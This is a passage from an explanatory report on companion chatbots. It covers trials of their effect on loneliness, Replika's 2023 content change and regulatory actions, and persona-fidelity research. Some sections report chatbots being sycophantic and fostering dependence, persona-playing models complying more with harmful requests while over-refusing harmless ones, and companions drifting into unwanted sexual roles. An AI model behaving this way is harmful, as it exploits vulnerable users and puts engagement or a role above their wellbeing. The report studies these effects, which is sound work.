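| Loneliness | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Social health (satisfaction with friends, family and community) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Wish for company, support or someone to talk to, day 7 (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| The same wish, day 14 | 1.94 | 1.49 |
| The same wish, day 21 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
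| Still doing the task at some point in the four weeks after the study | 22% | 62% |

The results suggest that Replika doesn't cure loneliness, but doesn't quickly ruin people's friendships either. It also wasn't very habit-forming. After the payments stopped, far more people kept playing the word games than kept using the chatbot.

However, the trial was too small to reliably detect modest effects. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, a study with 78 people in each group can reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The result makes a large average effect on loneliness unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one in either direction. Even a small harm would matter if it affected millions of users.

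The temporary difference in the wish for company is hard to interpret. Talking to Replika may have made people more eager to see their friends, which would be a point in its favour, or it may have reminded them of what they lacked. Participants said only whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so their answers fit both explanations.

#### Who thought it helped

Guingrich and Graziano were especially interested in anthropomorphism, attributing feelings, intentions or consciousness to something that isn't human. The more people wanted company at the start, the more they anthropomorphised Replika (a rank correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported larger effects on their dealings with other people (0.52), which they considered mostly positive.

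The researchers propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as human, which in turn makes it affect their other relationships. Their statistical model is consistent with this, but participants rated the chatbot's humanity and its effects in the same surveys, and the researchers did not vary either one experimentally. In the control group, people who anthropomorphised the word games more also reported larger effects on their social lives (0.33). Word games seem unlikely to have changed many friendships, so part of the correlation probably reflects how people answer questionnaires.

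The users who saw Replika as more human were the most convinced that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score differently on the separate, more detailed social health questionnaire. They may have noticed real effects that the questionnaire was too coarse to record, but their testimonials are the least certain part of the evidence for a company to rely on.

The trial offers little evidence about Replika's most devoted users. Its participants were paid to chat for 10 minutes a day and did not have to buy anything, whereas a person who pays for a romantic partner and talks to it for hours may react differently. Guingrich and Graziano compared more and less vulnerable participants, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health, and found that the reported effects did not differ in size, but the vulnerable group had only 31 people.

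### Did the people who liked Replika do better?

At the end of the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants for permission to collect their chats. A Princeton senior thesis, *Confiding in AI* (2026), analyses 36,027 turns from 52 of the Replika users. It sorts users' messages into 28 categories and Replika's into 16, then compares these with users' reports of their wellbeing and of how much they liked the chatbot.

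Liking the chatbot did not correlate with wellbeing. Users who liked it more tended to praise it and describe it as someone close to them. They also wrote more negative things about themselves, expressed more distress, and returned more often to the same unhappy thoughts. Worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness correlated with a largely different set of signs of distress.

Luka trained Replika using users' reactions and ratings, which measure something close to how much they liked it. If liking Replika is unrelated to wellbeing, Luka could have collected millions more ratings without getting any closer to what it advertised. Distressed people may also have liked Replika because they badly needed someone to listen, so a high rating could have come from someone in trouble.

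The evidence is still preliminary. The number of people matters more here than the number of turns, and a study of 52 people would miss a moderate correlation of 0.3 about four times in ten. Participants also had to agree to share their chats, and people with the most intimate conversations may have refused. In this group, knowing how much someone liked Replika did not help predict how they were doing, but that doesn't mean liking it is bad for people.

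The thesis also tested whether an evaluation based on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its own models, would catch Replika's bad replies. It checked 32 replies from days on which users had disclosed a crisis. The evaluation reliably flagged failures in acute crises, but it was inconsistent when users were distressed but not in immediate danger, and it almost never flagged sycophancy. Replika's own filters, which responded to keywords, phrases and patterns linked to self-harm, probably had a similar gap.

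### The removal of erotic role-play

*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who was lonely and bored after temporarily closing his business during the pandemic. He designed a Replika named Lily Rose, with pink hair and a face tattoo. They began as friends, but over three years the relationship became romantic and then sexual, with role-play in text messages and "selfies" of her nearly nude body.

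In early February 2023, Luka removed Replika's capacity for sexually explicit conversation. Such conversation had been central to relationships like Butterworth's, and people had been using the app that way for years.

#### Why Luka did it

On 2 February the Italian regulator ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and vulnerable people. Replika had no working age check, and its replies could be sexually explicit. Luka then blocked the app in Italy. The order did not require Luka to change what adults in other countries could do in the app.

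Kuyda gave a more general reason. As models became more powerful, she said, it was difficult to offer an unfiltered experience that was also "really safe for everyone", and Luka did not yet see a way to do it. The order probably had some influence, because at the end of March Luka listed its new limits on sexual conversation among its steps in response to the regulator. But the published record does not show whether Luka would have made the change without the order.

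#### What users lost

Users on Replika's unofficial Reddit forum wrote eulogies for their companions. Some said, to one another and in PC Gamer, that these relationships had become a lifeline for their mental health. One user quoted by TheGamer wrote, "We really had a connection and it's gone." The forum's moderators pinned a list of suicide hotlines and other mental health resources.

The change seems to have affected more than sexual conversations. A parent told the forum about a non-verbal autistic daughter who used Replika with filters already switched on. The daughter noticed that it behaved differently, and she missed her friend so much that the parent took the app away. This is only one report, but it suggests that Luka could not remove one kind of conversation without changing the rest of the companion's personality.

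In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues found that users perceived a break in their companion's identity, as if the old one had gone and another had taken its place. This perception predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. In further studies, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The episode shows that the loss was serious for some of Replika's users, but it can't show how many grieved, because people who post on a forum are probably more attached and more upset than the average user.

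#### The partial restoration

By 31 March, Luka had restored sexual conversations for some users. It told the Italian regulator that these were available to people who had been active on 1 February, but not to anyone who joined later. Its plans for Italy were stricter, with a free version and a paid one that allowed romance but not sex. Payment by card would serve as an additional age check, making the paywall a safety measure as well as a source of income.

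After this, what Replika would do depended partly on when a person had signed up. Two adults with the same wishes could get different companions because one had installed the app a month earlier. There was a good reason to treat them differently, since only the earlier user had a relationship to lose.

### What a company owes its existing users

A company has to be able to change its chatbot, and Luka had a serious problem with children using the app. But it had also invited adults to treat Replika as a partner and charged them for it. Users could not move a companion like Lily Rose to a competitor. In those circumstances, a company should at least warn people before a major change, explain it, and give them time to save their conversations and say goodbye. If the old version isn't doing them much harm, the company should probably let them keep it for a while, as Luka eventually did. It should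 also refund people who have paid for something it no longer offers.

The decision is harder when the company finds that the old version was harming its users. Those who depended on it most would probably protest most, so the company can't decide by the strength of the protest. Jun, the invented user who had stopped seeing his friends, might be devastated by a companion that no longer begged him to stay. But keeping the old version for him indefinitely would preserve the cause of the harm. A gradual change, with a way to reach human support, would remove that cause while respecting his attachment.

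Luka's case was easier, because the most urgent concern was about minors. An age check would have addressed much of that concern without changing adults' companions. There was little evidence that sexual role-play harmed the adults who chose it, but plenty that removing it overnight hurt some of them.

A company that aims at wellbeing also has to consider the distress that changing the companion may itself cause. Chai's month-long test of retention included only new users. If a company tested a safer version that way, the test might show an improvement even if the update would distress thousands of existing users, because new users never knew the old companion and so wouldn't mourn it. The company needs a separate test with people who already have a relationship with the companion, and it needs to follow them long enough to see whether the distress fades.

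### The Italian fine and the complaint in the United States

In May 2025 the Italian regulator announced that it had fined Luka €5 million. Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), its press release, gives the main grounds, all as they stood on 2 February 2023. Luka had not identified a legal basis for the different ways it used people's data. Its privacy policy was inadequate; among other faults, it was available only in English and did not say how long Luka would keep the data. And although Luka said that Replika was for adults, it had no way to check users' ages.

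At sign-up, the app asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block users who said they were under 18. Luka added an age check after the order of February 2023, but in 2025 the regulator still found it easy to get around. A child who had given a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app. The 24-hour wait after a failed attempt did not apply in a browser's private mode.

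The fine was therefore about data protection and children. The regulator did not decide whether Replika improved anyone's wellbeing, though it treated the intimacy of the conversations as a reason the failures were serious. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model, which might reveal more about what Replika was optimised for.

Luka appealed, and in May 2026 the regulator's website still described the appeal as pending. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, upheld OpenAI's challenge to another decision by the same regulator, according to a notice that replaced the text of Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Luka's case is separate and may end differently.

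The complaint in the United States bears more directly on whether Luka kept its promise. In January 2025, three organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to act against Luka. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), the 67-page complaint alleges deceptive marketing, faked testimonials, manipulative attempts to sell upgrades, and design choices that exploited users' vulnerabilities. These are allegations, not findings by the FTC, and Mills's account, from August 2026, mentions no decision.

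## What trials and long-run studies found about companion chatbots and wellbeing

Luka's evidence could not show whether Replika worked as promised, and the independent trial of the app was too small to detect modest effects. Other researchers have run larger trials of companion-like chatbots or followed users for a year. These studies test the main idea behind using engagement as a target, that a chatbot people enjoy and return to is probably doing them good.

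A conversation with a friendly chatbot often makes people feel better for a while. But the month-long trials of ordinary chatbot conversation found no lasting benefit, and the largest found that these conversations made people lonelier.

### Relief after one conversation

The best evidence in favour of companions comes from experiments that measure loneliness just before and after a chat. In the main experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), each participant talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. It also helped more than participants had expected.

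A further experiment examined why chatbots reduce loneliness. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, one that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat had the largest effect. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief mostly to "feeling heard", the sense that someone has received your words with attention, empathy and respect, and less to the chatbot's skill at conversation.

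In another experiment, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and it continued to reduce their loneliness throughout. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, adds that the chatbot had humanlike features such as a delay before each reply and a message that "Jessie is writing…".

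People who rate their loneliness twice in 15 minutes may guess that they are supposed to report an improvement. In another experiment designed to check this, participants rated their loneliness only afterwards, and those who used the companion still reported less of it than the comparison group. The relief is probably real, but it was measured at the end of a chat, and someone can feel better after every chat without becoming less lonely from one month to the next.

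### A chatbot, a stranger or a diary

A two-week trial with students gave a less favourable result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers at the university randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The chatbot worked no better than the journal.

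This seems to contradict the finding that a companion helps as much as a person, but the difference in length may explain it. A stranger can offer only a conversation in 15 minutes, but over two weeks they can become a friend, suggest lunch and introduce you to other people.

The comparison was also not quite fair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions, notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. These problems could explain some of the gap between the chatbot and the human partner, but not why two weeks of supportive conversation with the chatbot did no more than writing one sentence a day, unless the chatbot lacked memory and was a much worse companion as a result.

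### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They then measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which includes losing control over how much one uses it.

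None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. This revised result replaces the conclusions about the effects of voice in an earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025).

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Each of the three modes had about 330 people. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, groups of that size can reliably detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so the trial could have missed smaller ones.

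The trial found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This does not show that heavy use is harmful, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and a chatbot has no effect on anyone. Half of the lonely people use it heavily, and so do 10% of the others. Of the 220 heavy users, 150, or 68%, are lonely. Among the other 780 people, only 19% are. A survey would find that heavy users are more than three times as likely to be lonely as everyone else.

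### Making the same model friendlier or colder

The trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues comes closest to testing engagement as a target, because the researchers varied how much a chatbot showed what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. This includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience, and signs of being invested in the user.

The researchers could have written different instructions for each version of the chatbot, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions, for example by asking it to be more like a close friend. They used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Using pairs of friendly and detached replies, the researchers trained a vector $v$ which makes the model friendlier when they add it to the activations. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer of the model,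 the steered version is

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how the model is steered. At $\lambda = 1$ the model is warm and personal, at $-1$ it is formal and distant, and at 0 it behaves as usual. When the researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style, even the more strongly steered versions hardly changed style, while chatbots that relied on instructions changed a lot.

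The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available Meta model, and recruited 2,028 British adults to match the population in age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each participant to a version of the model with one of five doses of the vector, and the participant talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and then answered questions roughly a month later.

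The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
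| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

"Emotional health" combines answers about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and "social health" combines loneliness with contact with family and friends. These null results are unusually informative because the margin of error on emotional health runs only from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. A friendlier chatbot therefore almost certainly didn't change the average person's emotional health much over a month. The 21-day Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only effects about nine times as large.

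#### Liking it less and wanting it more

In the first session, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder, more formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly chatbots slightly less engaging over time and the formal ones more engaging.

Attachment changed in the opposite direction. People's sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People in every group also felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the friendlier versions. If feeling heard relieves loneliness in the short experiments, the decline may help explain why the relief doesn't build up.

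Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep reaching for a phone they no longer enjoy using. Among individual participants, 45% came to like and want the chatbot more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The other 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence.

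About one more person showed this sign for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one. The figure was one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. These numbers would be worrying in an app with millions of users, but they are based on a few weekly answers about sadness, which are far from enough to diagnose addiction.

People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a moderate dose of friendliness (0.5). At full strength, it put some of them off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about 0.3. A company that keeps tuning its chatbot for engagement could therefore end up near the dose that creates the most attachment, without improving users' wellbeing.

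#### Talking about feelings

Emotional conversations were at first more engaging than political ones, and they made people rely on the chatbot more. But after a month, people who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics.

This probably doesn't mean that the emotional conversations did harm. A month later, people who had discussed feelings were doing about as well as those who had only one session, while people who had discussed politics were doing somewhat better. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned between these two studies. But it suggests that the emotional conversations mostly took up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

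The trial has other limits. Raising the dose also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. Participants were paid and drawn from the general public, and most had not been looking for a companion. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far less capable than the chatbots people use now. Those newer chatbots might be better for their users, or just harder to give up.

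### The French trial

In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked a random half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

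*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot users also spent less time in person with friends and family. They still rated their conversations as pleasant, so a company that asked whether they enjoyed the chats would have concluded that the product was working.

Before collecting the main data, the researchers set out competing predictions in their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Daily conversations might help people sort out their feelings, or encourage them to ruminate, going over the same problems without resolving them. They might also give people the confidence to see others more, or become an easier substitute for seeing them. The results favour the predictions of rumination and substitution. Because the researchers had committed to the outcomes in advance, they could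 not pick out only the bad ones afterwards.

With so many participants, even a very small effect would be statistically significant. The researchers calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. So although they found that chatbot use made people lonelier on average, the effect may have been small.

Other factors may also explain some of the effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and they reported their own feelings and how often they used the chatbot. Someone who describes their worries for four weeks may just notice their loneliness more. The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't show whether writing about the same subjects in a diary would have had the same effect. The dinners are harder to explain this way, because people can count them and they don't depend much on mood.

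### Why the trials disagree

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a different kind of chatbot, a wellbeing app, with students at several institutions, who used it about three and a half days a week. After six weeks, they reported more positive emotion than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among the app's users.

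The researchers suspect this was partly because the app focused on real-world actions students could take to connect with others, such as expressing gratitude.

| Trial | Length | What the chatbot users were compared with | Result for the chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 2 weeks | A one-sentence journal | No less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
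| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder version of the same model | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier and less satisfied |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 6 weeks | A control group of students | Loneliness fell faster |

The French trial's finding of harm and the null results of Kirk and colleagues can both be correct, because the trials made different comparisons. If any daily chat with an AI takes a little time away from other people, a trial that compares two chatbots will miss this effect because it occurs in both groups, but the French trial could detect it.

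What people talk about may matter too. The French participants talked about personal matters, and Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones. Louis Fréget, one of the French researchers, told Osmonbekov that talking with an AI might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to call someone or go out. This is a guess, because the researchers never saw the conversations.

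The chatbot's aim is probably the most important difference for a company. The app that reduced loneliness aimed to get its users to do things with other people. This is only one trial, of students at a time of life when people make friends easily, but its result is a better reason for optimism than friendly chatbots' high ratings.

### A year of use, and the displacement hypothesis

Trials rarely last more than a few weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from repeated surveys of the same people. These surveys can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changes first, though less reliably than random assignment.

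Researchers from the lab that ran the UBC trial surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year, 404 Media reports. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek company from chatbots, which may in turn make them lonelier. The second step is less certain, because greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation but didn't significantly predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection.

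#### Testing displacement on Character.AI

The displacement hypothesis is that time with a chatbot replaces time with people, and that losing this human contact leaves users worse off. *Living with AI Companions* tests it with the 439 Character.AI users who answered both of its surveys, about a year apart. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

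People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship. Those with higher use at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person. For intensity of use, the standardised coefficient was −0.17, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people. More time with people in turn went with higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

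$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

The effect is very small. Once the researchers accounted for time spent with people, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was no longer statistically significant, as would be expected if chatbot use displaced that time.

We would also expect this if the causation ran the other way. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. Suppose the invented user Jun had stopped seeing his friends only because he moved to a city where he knew nobody. He would have had less human contact, lower wellbeing and more time for the chatbot, and the same coefficients would appear even if the chatbot hadn't displaced any of his time with people.

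The timing is another reason for caution. Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The researchers also estimated chatbot use between the surveys, and the more their estimate relied on answers from the first survey, the weaker its link with wellbeing became. If chatbots gradually lowered wellbeing, earlier use should probably have predicted it better.

The French trial is therefore the stronger evidence for displacement, even though it lasted only four weeks. It randomly assigned who used the chatbot, so the extra dinners eaten alone can't be due to lonelier people choosing to use it.

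#### People who drop out and chatbots that change

The Character.AI users who missed the second survey had been happier on average than those who completed it and had used the chatbots more. Most of the losses occurred because 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment website.

Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 on a seven-point scale in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, partly because the people who came back had been less happy from the beginning. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure, but they could not correct for events they didn't know about, such as a bereavement or a new relationship.

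Character.AI may also have changed during the study, so participants may have used several versions of it over the year. The surveys ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the researchers had no access to the company's updates to its models or moderation rules. Someone whose wellbeing fell might have been reacting to the chatbot itself or to the loss of a version they preferred, as many Replika users were in 2023.

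### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

Even when the average effect is near zero, some people may benefit a great deal and others may be harmed. The thirty students who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide would barely affect an average over a thousand users, and neither would thirty people who had become badly dependent.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Users with longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but frequency of use had no significant link with loneliness. After the researchers controlled for personality and social circumstances, session length no longer predicted loneliness. Users were lonelier if they were prone to anxiety and negative emotion, had few friends and relatives to turn to, or showed problematic use.

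The researchers then sorted the users into seven groups, two of which scored highest on problematic use. Users in the first, 18% of the sample, had the longest sessions but were less lonely than average. They had adequate social connections and said that the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people. Users in the second, 14% of the sample, were very lonely, had little social contact and preferred chatbots to people.

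Mei and Jun would probably fall into different groups, but a standard check showed so much overlap that many people would fit nearly as well in another group. It is also unclear whether people in the first group had friends because the chatbot had helped, or could use it heavily without much harm because they already had friends.

The earlier Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that people's reasons for using a chatbot matter more than how much they use it. More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.27), but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used them equally intensively (−0.48). The gap was wider among those who used chatbots most and those who confided in them most.

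Of the participants, 237 donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. The link between companionship and lower wellbeing also appeared in these chats (−0.27), so it doesn't depend only on how people describe themselves. The benefit of intensive use did not appear in them. That may be partly because the intensity questionnaire includes a question about being proud of using chatbots, and cheerful people may be more likely to say yes.

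People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and confided in it more. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot made up for the missing people, since having few of them did not appear to matter less to the wellbeing of companionship users. In the donated chats where users confided most, 61% of conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state may have low wellbeing for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and having it to turn to may have kept a few of them alive.

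The people who could gain or lose the most from a companion chatbot are also the hardest to study. Surveys include them but can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of the troubles that led them to it. Trials can, but the large ones have mostly recruited people who weren't looking for a companion. A better test would recruit people who already talk to one every day and randomly ask half of them to cut down. The distress after Replika's sudden change in 2023 is a reason to make the reduction gradual and to offer participants human support.

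## Staying in character as the target

The month-long trials suggest that a company may not be able to keep a promise to improve its users' lives. Persona fidelity is a more modest target. The user chooses or writes a character, and the chatbot succeeds if it plays the part.

### The case for playing the part

On this view, a companion chatbot is interactive fiction with the user as co-author. Readers judge a novel partly by whether its characters are convincing, and publishers aren't expected to show that it makes people less lonely. If a user writes a gruff lighthouse keeper who hates small talk, a chatbot that plays him as cheerful and chatty has failed, even if that would put her in a better mood.

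A company that makes staying in character the target doesn't have to decide what is good for the user. The same is true of a company that targets engagement, but staying in character gives the company no reason to prolong a conversation. For example, if the chatbot plays a lighthouse keeper who hates small talk, the character would be glad to end the conversation.

People also use fictional figures to explore minds, relationships and possible selves, according to psychological research cited in *ArcANE* (2026). Someone who finds it hard to stand up to a rude boss can rehearse with a rude character, and a chatbot that softened the character would spoil the practice.

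Staying in character can also protect users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled as likely to be by teenagers. One of the problems it found was that some companions drifted into romantic or sexual roles the user didn't want. A chatbot that kept to its intended role as a friend would have avoided this.

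But unlike a novel, a companion talks back and remembers its user. In the same posts, users felt guilt, grief or a sense of obligation even when they knew the companion was artificial. Many users also pick a character that a stranger wrote, which makes them much less of an author than writing their own would.

### How developers build a character

Developers usually describe the character in the model's written instructions. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, for example, tell the model that it is an expert actor, then give it a name, a profile with personality traits, and a scene. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write the process as

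$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reply at round $t$, $p$ is the character description, $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $u_t$ is the user's latest message and $f_\theta$ is the model.

Developers can improve the description by adding example dialogue. The word "sarcastic" fits many voices, and a few sarcastic lines narrow them down. They can also fine-tune the model on the character's speech, which changes $f_\theta$ itself. *Point of Order* (2025) compared the two approaches in simulated civic debates, measuring how accurately a classifier identified the speaker. Between early and late turns, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.080 with fine-tuning.

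A companion that talks to someone for months also needs a memory. The app typically stores facts from old conversations and adds the relevant ones to what the model reads. Without this, a companion playing a lighthouse keeper may forget the name of the keeper's dog.

### How researchers score a performance

In PersonaChat, an early benchmark from 2018, pairs of paid participants got to know each other in conversation, each with an assigned profile of about five sentences that listed facts such as having two dogs or liking to ski. Researchers could then check whether a chatbot given such a profile contradicted it. Staying in character takes more than getting the facts right, since a chatbot playing Hamlet can remember that he is from Denmark and still talk like a customer service agent.

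Luz de Araujo and colleagues have a language model score each reply from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, speaking style, and consistency in role. They also interview the character with a standard personality questionnaire and compare the answers with the expected profile. One of the researchers rated 250 outputs by hand, and these ratings agreed fairly well with the model's scores (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

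PersonaGym, a widely used benchmark with 200 personas and 10,000 questions, scores each answer on its own, as *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) notes. Other tests look for contradictions across several answers. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) cross-examined eight groups of persona chatbots, with each question building on earlier answers. All eight groups were less consistent than 63 real people, both in avoiding contradictions and in giving the same answer when asked again. These chatbots were stand-ins for survey participants, but users of a companion chatbot may ask about its past for years.

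#### Heroes and villains

Yi and colleagues tested how well 18 leading models of 2025 played 800 characters from novels. A model judge looked for inconsistencies and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the highest one and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times, with lapses of severity 2 and 3, scores $5 - 2.5 - 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8$.

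| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96, and Qwen3-Max scored lowest, with 2.33. A common fault was making villains shout instead of scheme. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two cunning rulers trade insults and threats.

Yi and colleagues think safety training is responsible, because it discourages deceit and manipulation. This is plausible, and Anthropic's Claude models, which are known for their safety training, did rank in the lower half of the villain table. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 ranked below every Claude model. The judge also took more points off loyal heroes for failing to show loyalty than off cruel villains for failing to show cruelty, and safety training can hardly discourage loyalty. Settling the question would require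 comparing the same model before and after safety training.

### How a character fades

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. Fidelity to the character fell in both kinds, and it fell further with ordinary requests. Larger models stayed in character better, but their fidelity also fell.

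As the conversations went on, the characters became more like each model's default assistant. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished them from it had fallen by 41%. The conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the character description was still available. It may have less influence as the text around it grows.

Almost no conversation with a general assistant lasts a hundred rounds, but a companion chatbot's user can reach that total within a few conversations. At Xiaoice's average of 23 turns per conversation, a user would reach it during the fifth.

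The default assistant isn't completely stable either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual persona when discussing code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems, which is when a companion most needs to be predictable.

### Does a role weaken a model's safety behaviour?

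Playing a character can make a model worse at judging which requests to refuse, at least early in a conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character were at first more likely to go along with harmful requests than the same models without one. They were also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests and ended up close to their default behaviour. Some of their safety probably came back because the character had faded. If so, a company that uses better memory and fine-tuning to keep its characters vivid may also preserve the weaker safety of the first few rounds. It should repeat its safety tests whenever fidelity improves, and test the models in character, because tests of the plain model would miss the problem.

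### A cold character and a distressed user

Suppose Nadia, a nursing student, writes a character for a gothic story. Lady Morwen is an aristocrat who despises weakness and never comforts anyone. Nadia plays a disgraced servant who begs for her job back. Lady Morwen tells her to get up because she is creasing the carpet, and Nadia enjoys the scene.

An hour later, Nadia writes that she failed her exam this morning, hasn't told anyone and doesn't see the point of going on. Lady Morwen would naturally answer that weak people always want an audience, and that reply would get full marks for fidelity. If the chatbot comforted Nadia instead, a judge might call that a lapse of severity 4, which would lower the score by 2.4 points under Yi and colleagues' formula.

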